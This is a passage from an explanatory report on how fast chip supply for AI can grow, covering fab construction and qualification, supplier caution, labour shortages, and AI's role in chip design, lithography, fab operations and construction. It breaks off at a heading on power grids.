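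Process qualification is hard to speed up because engineers have to wait for trial wafers, as they do when a fab changes a material. If each round takes four months, three rounds in succession would take a year. Engineers save time by testing short sequences of steps separately and starting new wafers before the previous ones are finished. But they can't see how the whole process performs until some wafers have gone all the way through.

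Reaching full output takes the further one to two years that TSMC's C.C. Wei described, as the fab installs more machines and improves its yield. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, the successor to 2nm, build capacity for it and reach high output. TSMC can therefore expand fastest by adding capacity for a process it already runs. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but demand for AI chips has led it to build more 3nm fabs, as Wei explained on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

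#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and broke ground in 2021. According to Focus Taiwan, commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that the fab took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan (South China Morning Post, *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*).

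Permits caused part of the delay. In Taiwan, TSMC builds in industrial zones where it generally needs one permit from a central authority, while Arizona required thousands of approvals from city, county, state and federal bodies, according to a press report quoted in Hot Air's *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025). Local authorities often had no rules for chip plants, so TSMC hired experts, who wrote 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million. That is about 0.05% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend on its first three Arizona fabs, so the lost time mattered far more than the expense.

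Faster federal reviews alone might not help much. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of US environmental permits, and state and local governments issue most of the rest, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*.

Wei also blamed gaps in the local supply chain and a shortage of skilled workers, as reported in The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). In July 2023, TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people to install the equipment. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had 12,000 workers on the site every day at the time and was negotiating visas for about 500 engineers from Taiwan. Production started slightly earlier than the revised date.

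TSMC finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027. Installing the machines and qualifying the process will therefore take about 15 to 17 months, even though TSMC has made 3nm chips in Taiwan since 2022. Removing every American permit requirement would not shorten this period much.

TSMC is starting fabs in Arizona more often. It broke ground on the third in 2025, on the fourth in March 2026 and on the fifth later the same year, according to Mint. It can reuse the rules it has already written and keep experienced crews on the site. How much this shortens construction will only become clear when the later fabs begin production.

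New processes will probably still reach Arizona later than Taiwan. Wei has said that a new process is so complicated that the first fab to run it has to be close to the research staff (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*). The people who designed the process have to help solve problems in that first fab, and most of them live in Taiwan.

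### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making a product as they make more of it. In many industries, the cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time *cumulative output*, the total number of units made so far, doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which uses the pattern to estimate the future cost of fusion power, gives the formula as:

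Y = aX^b

Here Y is the average cost of a unit, X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. The *learning rate*, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, follows from b:

learning rate = 1 − 2^b

Suppose the first machine of a new type costs $100 million and the learning rate is 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses for Wright's aeroplanes. The exponent b is then about −0.32. The cost falls to $80 million at the second machine, $64 million at the fourth, $51 million at the eighth and about $11 million at the thousandth.

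The formula does not include time, so how fast costs fall depends on how quickly cumulative output doubles. If a factory has made 10 machines and makes 10 more each month, its cumulative output doubles in one month. The next doubling takes two months and the one after that takes four. At the same rate of production, the eleventh doubling would take 85 years. Costs keep falling at a steady pace only if output keeps growing. If annual output doubles every year, cumulative output eventually doubles every year too, and a 20% learning rate then reduces costs by about 20% a year.

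Boeing's B-17 bomber shows how much the rate of production matters. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble one in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Over the same period, the number of B-17s that its Seattle plant had delivered since the start of 1940 rose from about 200 to about 6,600. This was just over five doublings, so the hours fell by roughly 30% with each doubling. Boeing made this progress in three years because the government kept buying more bombers. At the 1941 rate of 144 a year, those bombers would have taken about 45 years to build.

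A learning curve also doesn't predict when a factory will open, and it describes costs rather than prices, which shortages can push up even as costs fall. It may not show that repetition caused the savings, because companies often spend more on research as they produce more, and research reduces costs too. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* treats research as a separate effect, but notes that models with only cumulative output remain more common because data are scarce. If research causes much of the decline, producing more of the same chips would reduce costs less than the curve predicts.

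### Why suppliers expand cautiously

A supplier that has been sold out for years may still hesitate to build as much as it can, because a fab it approves in late 2026 will reach full output around 2030 and need customers for years afterwards. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real when the company was planning to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, and that it had to invest the money carefully, Tom's Hardware reported.

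Memory makers have good reason to fear a glut. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, both after prices collapsed. In 2023, a glut cost SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip division billions of dollars. Most of the cost of a memory chip is the fab, which the maker has to pay for whether or not it runs. In a glut, each maker therefore keeps producing as long as the price covers materials and electricity, and prices can fall far below the full cost. Chinese solar companies had the same problem after expanding rapidly, and several of the largest lost money in 2024.

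Suppliers also can't be sure that their orders reflect real demand. A customer that needs 100 machines but expects to receive only half of its order may ask for 200. If every customer does this, demand looks twice as large as it is, and the extra orders disappear as soon as supply improves. *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) warns that chipmakers may be buying too much equipment now because they fear shortages.

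Equipment makers are especially vulnerable to a slowdown in chip demand because most of the machines they sell are used to expand capacity. Suppose chipmakers own 1,000 machines and replace 50 each year. If they also expand by 10%, they order 150. If demand for chips then stops growing, they order only the 50 replacements, and equipment makers lose two thirds of their sales even though nobody is using fewer chips.

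The down payments that ASML requires make it expensive for customers to order machines they don't need. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, described them as "enough to hurt" if customers cancel, according to Khaleej Times. Before ASML accepts orders for 2029 and 2030, it wants to assess whether customers will be ready for the machines and whether it can make enough of them. Dassen said he didn't want to fill those years with orders from the first customers to ask and then have to turn others away.

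Some of ASML's shareholders are in no hurry to see the shortage end. Nick Rossolillo of Chip Stock Investor, which owns ASML shares, told NDTV Profit that "staying capacity constrained protects the business" in years of weaker orders. He expects such years around 2028 and 2029, after chipmakers have finished several new plants. But he was satisfied with ASML's current pace of expansion, as long as it continued.

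TSMC tries to check demand by talking to the chip designers it supplies and to their customers, mainly cloud companies. It expects to spend much more over the next three years than over the past three, but in July 2026 it would not give a figure. When an analyst asked for the schedule of its planned $265 billion investment in Arizona, CEO C.C. Wei said it would depend on the market. TSMC can therefore slow the investment if demand weakens, even after announcing the total.

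Customers can take on some of the risk by paying for capacity themselves, as some have reportedly offered to do at SK Hynix. This protects the supplier if demand for the new capacity disappears, but not if the added supply lowers the price of everything else it makes. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 units at a profit of $10 each, for a total of $1,000. A customer then pays for a line that adds 20 units, and the larger supply reduces the profit to $7 per unit. The maker now earns $840, even though the new line cost it nothing. It would therefore also want a long-term contract at a fixed price.

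Caution seems to be delaying TSMC's expansion less than before. Its forecast of the equipment it would need nearly doubled within six months, and it is building four to five times as many fabs at once as usual, according to AsiaAI.FYI. TSMC says it now lacks workers and tools. In June 2026, Wei said that equipment for advanced chips was in short supply and that equipment makers blamed a shortage of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). This is compatible with TSMC's more confident statement in July if the company had already adjusted its plans to the equipment it could get.

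### Builders, technicians and engineers

If each of TSMC's nearly 20 simultaneous projects took 30–40 million hours of work, the total would be 600–800 million hours, enough to occupy 100,000 to 130,000 full-time workers for three years. The true number is probably lower because some of the projects are packaging plants. But many of the workers need skills that take years to acquire. An American pipefitter's apprenticeship, for example, typically lasts about five years, longer than it takes to build a fab.

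Experienced crews save time in ways that are difficult to copy. Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews build fabs all the time and don't need the details. A region that builds one fab and then stops loses this advantage as its crews move to other work. That may partly explain why American fabs took longer to build as the number of new ones fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s.

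Modern fabs are highly automated and need relatively few people to move wafers, but running them depends on engineers who can work out why a machine has drifted or a yield has fallen. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. When it sends experienced engineers to a new fab abroad, the fabs at home have to do without them. The wartime aircraft industry could train beginners for simple assembly steps, but the work of an experienced process engineer is much harder to break into such steps.

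Higher wages help one company attract workers from another, but they don't create many more experienced engineers within a year or two. TSMC can partly make up for the shortage by pairing new recruits with veterans, though this leaves the veterans less time for their own work.

### Physical, organisational and financial delays

Some delays are *physical*. Concrete has to harden, machines take time to assemble, and wafers have to go through their processing steps in order. *Organisational* delays come from permits, inexperienced crews, poor coordination and slow training. *Financial* delays happen when a company could start building but waits because it doubts that demand will last.

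By a rough calculation, a chipmaker could take anywhere from less than three years to about seven to commit money to a new fab, build it and reach full output. In the slow case, the chipmaker waits two years before committing money. TSMC took about that long after the start of the AI boom to raise its capital spending above its earlier peak. The chipmaker then needs 38 months to get a US fab from permits to first wafers, and two more years to reach full output. In the fast case, it commits money at once, builds the fab in 20 months, like the Taiwanese fab that Blaschitz described, and reaches full output a year later.

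Financial delays account for two years of the four-and-a-half-year difference, and mostly organisational delays account for another one and a half. The remaining year comes from the slower rise to full output, which probably has physical and organisational causes. The fast case still contains avoidable delays, so the physical minimum must be less than its 32 months. But to get far below that, engineers would have to change the chipmaking process itself, for example by reducing the number of steps or the time wafers wait between them.

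Shorter delays would bring each fab into production earlier and let the same crew build more fabs in a decade, because it could start its next project after 20 months instead of 38. But ASML would still have to supply the EUV machines for all of them.

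## AI in chip design and process research

A better chip design gets more useful computation from each wafer, so it can ease a wafer shortage without a new fab or another EUV machine from ASML. Designers can shrink the circuits so that more fit on a wafer, or arrange the chip so that its circuits spend less time waiting for data. Process researchers can find ways to make smaller transistors.

If the circuits that multiply matrices take up 40% of a processor die and AI makes them 10% smaller, the die shrinks by 4% and each wafer holds about 4% more dies. But each die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the extra dies add few finished processors while HBM is the bottleneck.

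### What AI does at each stage of design

Architects first decide what a chip should contain, such as how many computing units it has and how much memory sits beside each. Logic designers then describe the circuits in a language such as SystemVerilog. This description is called *register-transfer level* code, or RTL, because it specifies how data move between registers, which are small data stores, at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check that the RTL does what the architects intended. Software then turns the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, and physical designers decide where everything goes. Sending the finished layout to the fab is called the *tape-out*.

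AI's effect on chip architecture is the least documented. An agent can simulate many variants of a processor and keep the best, and *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) applies autonomous improvement to an out-of-order core, a processor that reorders its instructions to avoid waiting. But this work refines a familiar kind of processor, whereas deciding what a new accelerator should be good at requires guessing what AI models will be like in two or three years.

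The best results are in register-transfer level (RTL) design. When OpenAI designed its first accelerator, Jalapeño, its models rewrote the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI estimates that this reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, according to *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. One new multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These circuits worked in the manufactured chip.

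OpenAI then tried the same method on designs by AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs. Its models improved important GPU blocks by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, even though AMD's engineers had already optimised them carefully. The 14% is the best result for a block and combines three quantities, so a wafer will not produce 14% more GPUs. AMD put some of the changes into a design that it has sent for manufacturing, and it confirmed single-digit gains in a future flagship processor. OpenAI estimates that the work took less than five months, when it would normally have taken about a year.

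RTL suits AI because software can check the answer. In the AMD project, tools from Synopsys, one of the two largest makers of chip design software, tested whether each rewritten circuit still behaved like the original and estimated its area and power. A model can therefore try many rewrites and discard the failures without building anything. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, doubted that the models had found anything on Jalapeño that human designers couldn't have. He said in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* that experts recognised ideas from their own lists but would have needed another month to reach them.

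Google's best-known result of this kind, from AlphaEvolve, is much smaller. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU. DeepMind gave no percentage for the saving. It also acknowledged that the software that turns RTL into cells had independently made the same improvement later in the process, so the effect on the finished chip was probably close to zero. AlphaEvolve did more for Google's existing hardware. Its scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and its faster matrix code cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

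Verification matters because a serious error found after tape-out means paying for new masks and waiting months for new chips. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects had successful first silicon. AI agents can write test programs, run them and trace a failure back to a line of code. But OpenAI used conventional software for the final checks on Jalapeño. "There's no real alternative today," its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

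AI has a longer history in physical layout, where Synopsys and Cadence have sold AI-assisted tools for several years. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, covers systems that generate a layout directly and others that operate existing layout software. But according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*, AI contributed much less to Jalapeño's layout than to writing its code, and the layout depended largely on human engineers and the chip company Broadcom.

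### Jalapeño, a chip designed with its developer's own models

Jalapeño is the best-documented accelerator that an AI developer has designed with help from its own models. TSMC manufactured it, and the first chips reached OpenAI in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). OpenAI planned to begin using them in its data centres by the end of the year.

The team went from its first RTL to tape-out in nine months, not counting earlier work on the architecture. Ho says this usually takes 18 to 24 months, even for companies that can reuse parts of an older design, which OpenAI could not. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whom OpenAI invited to test the chip for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast.

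People still did much of the work. The team averaged just under 100 people, and Broadcom contributed most of the physical design. Ho said that AI had made the engineers "super productive" without replacing them. The team also kept the project simple by avoiding difficult new technologies such as stacking processor dies. No second team designed the same chip without AI, so nobody can say how much of the time saved came from the models and how much from talented engineers, a generous budget and a cautious design. Ho would not promise that the next chip would also take nine months, but he said AI would make it faster than it would otherwise be.

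In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. It divided each chip's results by its rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the NVIDIA packages. Multiplying by those ratings again gives the work per package:

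| AI model running on the chips | NVIDIA system | Jalapeño's work per watt, relative to NVIDIA | Jalapeño's work per package, relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Jalapeño therefore helps more with a shortage of electricity than with a shortage of packages or memory. It has 216 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, three quarters as much as a B300. It did only 2% to 11% more work per gigabyte of this scarce memory than the GB300 systems. Its advantage is much larger when users need very fast answers. Most of that advantage probably comes from designing the chip only to run language models, which engineers could have done without AI.

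AI also helps get more performance out of existing chips. When the first Jalapeño chips arrived, OpenAI's models wrote and tuned the low-level programs that run on them. One program for attention, the operation that relates words in a text to each other, went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to about 89% in roughly 40 hours. Because the starting point was extremely poor, this increase is better evidence of how quickly the models worked than of how much they added. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those human experts had already written, which is a better measure of the improvement. Such gains need no new masks or wafers, and engineers can install the improved programs within days.

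### Agents that design whole processors

Some researchers have tried to design chips without human engineers. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. In 12 hours, without human help, the agent wrote the RTL and the tests, corrected its errors, and operated the layout software until the design met its speed target. The processor should run at 1.48 gigahertz, and its benchmark score is about the same as that of an Intel laptop chip from 2011.

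The agent produced a layout file ready for tape-out, not a manufactured chip. The design measures only 70 by 70 micrometres, and an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres would have about 160,000 times its area. Much of a large die consists of repeated units, so designing it isn't 160,000 times as hard, but engineers have to supply all those units with power and data and remove their heat. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites the same team's later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0*, in which an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

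OpenAI tested its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one experiment, the models had to make an existing core faster, and in the other they had to write one from a specification. A design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. All five models did better when they started from scratch. OpenAI attributed this partly to their being able to leave out functions that didn't affect the test programs, though a customer might have needed those functions.

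Other researchers still want a person involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent wrote a structured plan for several simple processors, then the code and tests, and a human architect helped debug them. *QiMeng* (2025) sets out a plan for fully automated design of processors and their software, in which a specialised language model supports separate hardware and software agents. The researchers could not simply build the complete system from the bottom up because each layer was too difficult.

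### The AlphaChip dispute

Google's claim that AI could lay out chips better than people led to one of the longest disputes in this field. It is about how to place *macros*, large blocks such as memories that physical designers position before software fills in millions of small cells around them. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes power.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes a system later named AlphaChip. The system places macros on a grid one at a time. Once all are placed, software adds the small cells and scores the layout on wire length, wire crowding and cell density. The system learns from this score by trial and error, first on earlier chip blocks and then on the new one. The researchers claimed that in under six hours it produced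 layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months, and that Google had used it for its next TPU.

The claim was already controversial inside Google. A group led by Satrajit Chatterjee found that older methods could do better, but Google declined to publish the group's paper. The company dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, saying it had cause, and he later sued.

Outside researchers found it hard to repeat the work because Google had not released its TPU designs or all of its code. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing parts and published its assessment in 2023. In its tests, *simulated annealing* and a commercial tool from Cadence usually beat Google's method. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. At first it also accepts some changes for the worse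 so that it doesn't get stuck. Kahng's group also found that Google's code benefited from starting positions that a commercial tool had calculated. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who now works at Synopsys, questioned the original comparisons in a separate critique.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and removed it after a second review. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum by the Google researchers, who also released a trained version of AlphaChip. Google DeepMind said that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks in Google's sixth-generation TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by the company's human experts.

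Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said Kahng's group had skipped training on earlier blocks, which was central to the method, and had used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many GPUs. They also said the group had stopped training too early and had tested older, unrepresentative chip designs.

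Kahng's group responded in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) by testing the trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. On a design with 532 macros for TSMC's 7nm process, simulated annealing produced shorter wires and a better score than AlphaChip in a fraction of the computing time. This at least partly answers the objections about prior training and old processes. Google could still reply that AlphaChip works best after training on a company's own blocks, which is how Google uses it.

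The evidence supports Google's statement that it uses AlphaChip in real products, but not the broader claim that the method beats the best conventional software. Google compared its TPU layouts with those of its own engineers, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that AlphaChip learns inefficiently because it gets no score until the layout is complete, and proposes using experts' layouts to learn what makes a placement good. Even if Google is entirely right, shortening wires by 6% in some blocks improves speed and power use only slightly and adds few chips per wafer.

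### Computing lithography masks

A lithography machine projects the pattern for each layer of a chip from a mask. Light spreads out and interferes with itself at the edges of very small shapes, so a sharp rectangle on the mask would print as a rounded blob. Engineers therefore distort the mask to compensate. Their software simulates the printed image, compares it with the intended pattern, adjusts the billions of shapes on the mask, and repeats. The most accurate method, inverse lithography, works backwards from the intended pattern and often produces curved shapes, but takes much more computation.

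NVIDIA said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could process a mask overnight, a job that used to take two weeks. In 2024 it said that a typical set of masks for a chip could take 30 million hours of processor time or more, and reported tests with TSMC in which cuLitho ran 45 times as fast for curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for simpler ones. These gains came from moving the calculation from ordinary processors to GPUs. NVIDIA then doubled the speed by adding a neural network that predicts a nearly correct mask, so the conventional simulation has fewer corrections to make.

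AI therefore contributed a factor of about two. NVIDIA published the benchmark and sells both the software and the GPUs, while TSMC helped develop the software and uses it. Neither company is independent, though TSMC would have little reason to adopt a tool that didn't save it time. The benefit to chip supply is indirect. Process researchers can test a revised mask sooner, and fabs can use curved shapes on more layers. Curved shapes print more reliably and can improve yield.

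### What hardware research returns

Past research gives an estimate of how much chips would improve if AI systems could do the work of many more chip researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that each doubling of research input in computing hardware has led to about five doublings of computation per dollar, or roughly a 32-fold increase.

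Economists have described the same history much less favourably. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

Both findings can be true, because Forethought measures how far chips improved and Bloom and colleagues measure what it took to keep improving them at the same speed. From 1971 to 2014, a doubling every two years gives 21.5 doublings. Multiplying the number of researchers by 18 takes about 4.2 doublings. So:

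21.5 doublings of transistors ÷ 4.2 doublings of researchers ≈ 5

Bloom and colleagues' figures therefore give nearly the same return as Forethought's. This agreement is not strong independent confirmation, because both sets of figures cover the same industry over overlapping decades.

A simplified example shows how a high return and falling productivity can occur together. Suppose a fixed number of researchers need two years to double chip performance. At a return of five, each further doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so five doublings take 13.5 years. If a group with twice as many researchers is twice as fast overall, its first doubling takes one year and all five take 6.7 years. The next doubling would then take the larger group two years, so the industry has to double the number of researchers again to bring that back to one year. AI could supply this growing research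 effort if it can do the work.

The figure of five probably overstates what AI would achieve by thinking alone, because it covers all research inputs, including laboratories, machines and trial wafers. Forethought expects a lower return from researchers' mental work by itself. Doubling the number of researchers also rarely doubles the pace of research, because some pursue the same ideas and others wait for the same equipment. Computation per dollar can improve because chips get cheaper, which doesn't help a company that can't get enough wafers at any price. Forethought still thinks that each doubling of mental work would more than double the output, which matters for whether the chip technology loop could speed itself up.

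### Physical limits

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current approach and about a million-fold if it came close to *Landauer's limit*. This limit is the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

At its rated peak, Jalapeño does 13.4 million billion simple 4-bit operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly 20 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A conventional circuit erases many bits per operation, so the real gap is smaller, and a million-fold improvement is a plausible upper bound. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further, but nobody has built a competitive processor that way.

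Ordinary transistors will run into other limits long before that. They need enough voltage to switch reliably, they leak current, and charging the wires between them takes energy. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accounted for these losses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), and estimated a maximum of about 4.7 million billion 4-bit operations per joule. Jalapeño is rated at about 19 thousand billion, so by this estimate efficiency could still improve roughly 250-fold. If it doubled every two years, it would improve 100-fold in about 13 years and reach the limit in about 16.

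These limits concern energy, and computation per wafer may improve more slowly. TSMC says its 2nm process uses 25–30% less power than its improved 3nm process at the same speed but fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area. Better processes now help more with a shortage of electricity than with a shortage of wafers, unless designers find better ways to use the transistors.

### Why experiments and fabrication limit the speed-up

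AI can check a rewritten circuit in software within minutes, but process researchers have to run physical experiments. They can simulate how a new etching gas will shape a trench a few nanometres wide, but the simulation leaves out impurities, worn machine parts and other details that may decide the result. Each full round of experiments can take four months, as with the trial wafers in a new fab, however quickly the team analyses the results.

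Suppose a new process needs 12 such rounds, or four years. Eliminating the two weeks of analysis between rounds would save less than six months. If AI chose the experiments well enough to need only six rounds, it would save two years. Researchers can also test more variants in each round or move trial wafers to the front of every queue. But these trials need the same scarce machines that make chips for customers, so more research can mean fewer chips in the short run.

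Forethought gives further reasons why AI will probably automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices inside companies such as TSMC and ASML, so AI developers have little of it to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and checking a model's answer requires waiting for a physical test.

Even a project that uses an established process has to wait for the fab. A conventional team might take 21 months from its first RTL to tape-out, the middle of Ho's range. The fab might then take six months to return the chips, and testing and preparation might take seven more, about the time between Jalapeño's arrival in May and its planned use at the end of the year. That adds up to 34 months. Shortening the design to nine months, as OpenAI did, would reduce the total to 22. If AI did the design in a day, the project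 would still take 13 months, only 2.6 times as fast as the conventional one.

The first version of a chip may also not be worth mass-producing. A revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the original, and Tom's Hardware takes this as a sign that the original may have contained design oversights by people or AI. Engineers have to wait for the fab to make each revision, though they can shorten the wait if they change only the upper layers of wiring.

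OpenAI also does not plan to start a new chip every nine months. Ho said the underlying technologies would not be ready, and that a chip only 2% better than the last would not justify replacing the ones already in use. Any new design also needs time to make a difference, because none of the hardware already installed uses it. OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The chip isn't designed for training new models, so at first it can help train OpenAI's next models only by taking over other work and freeing NVIDIA's GPUs for training.

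## AI in factories, construction, power grids and materials research

OpenAI's models helped shorten the time it took to design Jalapeño, but TSMC still had to manufacture the chip, and it needs a data centre and electricity to run. AI could speed up some of this physical work too. Companies made many claims about these uses in 2025 and 2026, but independent measurements are rare, and some of the best results come from conventional software.

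### Fabs

Inspection machines photograph wafers between processing steps to look for defects. According to *SemiFA* (2026), an engineer then compares the images with a reference, checks the machines' alarm logs and the wafers' history, and writes a report on the likely cause. The paper proposes using four AI agents to describe the defect, suggest causes, judge how serious it is and recommend changes to the machine's settings.

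Detecting faults quickly matters because a faulty machine keeps damaging wafers until someone notices. If it processes 20 wafers an hour, finding the fault after one hour instead of eight saves 140 wafers. According to Micron, a flaw that nobody notices until the final tests can affect thousands of wafers.

Better defect detection can raise yield, the share of chips that work, but the gain is limited. Suppose a fab starts enough wafers each month for 100,000 chips, and 70% of them work. Raising the yield to 80% would give 80,000 working chips instead of 70,000, or 14% more. Perfect yield would give 43% more. A fab that already has a 90% yield could gain at most 11%.

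AI could also help a new process reach its normal yield sooner. If yield rises steadily from 40% to 80% over a year and then stays there, it averages 70% over the first two years. If the rise takes six months, the average is 75%, so the fab makes about 7% more working chips in those two years, but the same number per year after that.

Scheduling is difficult because wafers return to the same types of machine dozens of times, so new and nearly finished wafers compete for the same machines. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which decisions work well. Researchers have tried this approach in simulated fabs since at least 2019. A simulation can leave out breakdowns and urgent orders, so success there doesn't guarantee the same gain in a real fab. If the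 bottleneck machine is idle 8% of the time because the right wafers haven't arrived, perfect scheduling would increase output by about 9%.

Maintenance software looks for signs of wear so that technicians can replace a part before it fails. If the software kept the bottleneck machine in working order 84% of the time instead of 80%, output would rise by 5%. A fab that also scheduled its work perfectly and raised its yield from 70% to 80% would make about 30% more chips in total. This gain would be valuable, but the fab could not repeat it every year.

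Memory makers are testing AI agents in their factories. SK Hynix has begun introducing them on packaging and testing lines in Cheongju and expects to finish evaluating them by the end of the year, according to Korean press reports in TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*. It also plans to install 2,000 NVIDIA GPUs there for its agents and for digital twins (detailed simulations of the factory). Samsung reportedly requires suppliers to include AI agents in new equipment. Neither company has reported a measured increase in yield from these agents. SK Hynix also considers AI-driven yield improvements when it evaluates employees, which gives them a reason to overstate AI's contribution.

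Micron says its newest memory process, 1-gamma, reached mature yields faster than any of its earlier ones, and that each recent process has improved faster than the one before. AI may have contributed, but so may better equipment and more experienced engineers. An independent test would have to introduce the AI software on some production lines, leave similar lines unchanged and compare their yields.

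### Construction

AI can help designers find pipes that would run through beams, put thousands of building tasks in a workable order and draft permit applications. Robots already mark floor plans on concrete, drill ceilings and tie reinforcing bars. But there is little independent evidence of how much time any of this saves on a project as large as a fab or a power station.

Suppose a project takes 36 months, including nine for planning and permits. If AI makes that stage ten times faster, it takes less than one month, and the project finishes about 8 months sooner, a saving of 22%. Even if planning and permits took no time at all, the saving would be only 25%.

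This example assumes that officials also work ten times faster. If preparing documents takes three of the nine months and officials need the other six, using AI to speed up only the documents saves 2.7 months, or less than 8%. Officials could use AI to check applications too, but public hearings and legal appeals would still take time.

Some owners also wait after they receive a permit, and faster permits would not shorten that wait. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned utility, recently received the first American construction permit for a small modular reactor, a small nuclear power plant. DiGangi (2026) reported in November, in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, that the utility had "not yet decided" whether to build the reactor.

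Robots could save more time because they would do work that takes up the other 27 months of the example. If they did half of that work twice as fast, and the rest didn't delay them, the project would finish almost seven months sooner. This would be hard to achieve in a fab, where crews have to make about 100,000 connections in crowded spaces that change every day, whereas a factory robot repeats the same movement in a fixed place. Prefabrication lets robots do more of the work in a factory, but companies can use it without AI.

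Late equipment can cancel out the time saved in construction. If a power station's turbine arrives in month 36, after the building is due to be finished, completing the building eight months early won't bring the station into operation any sooner.

### Power grids

#### Connection studies

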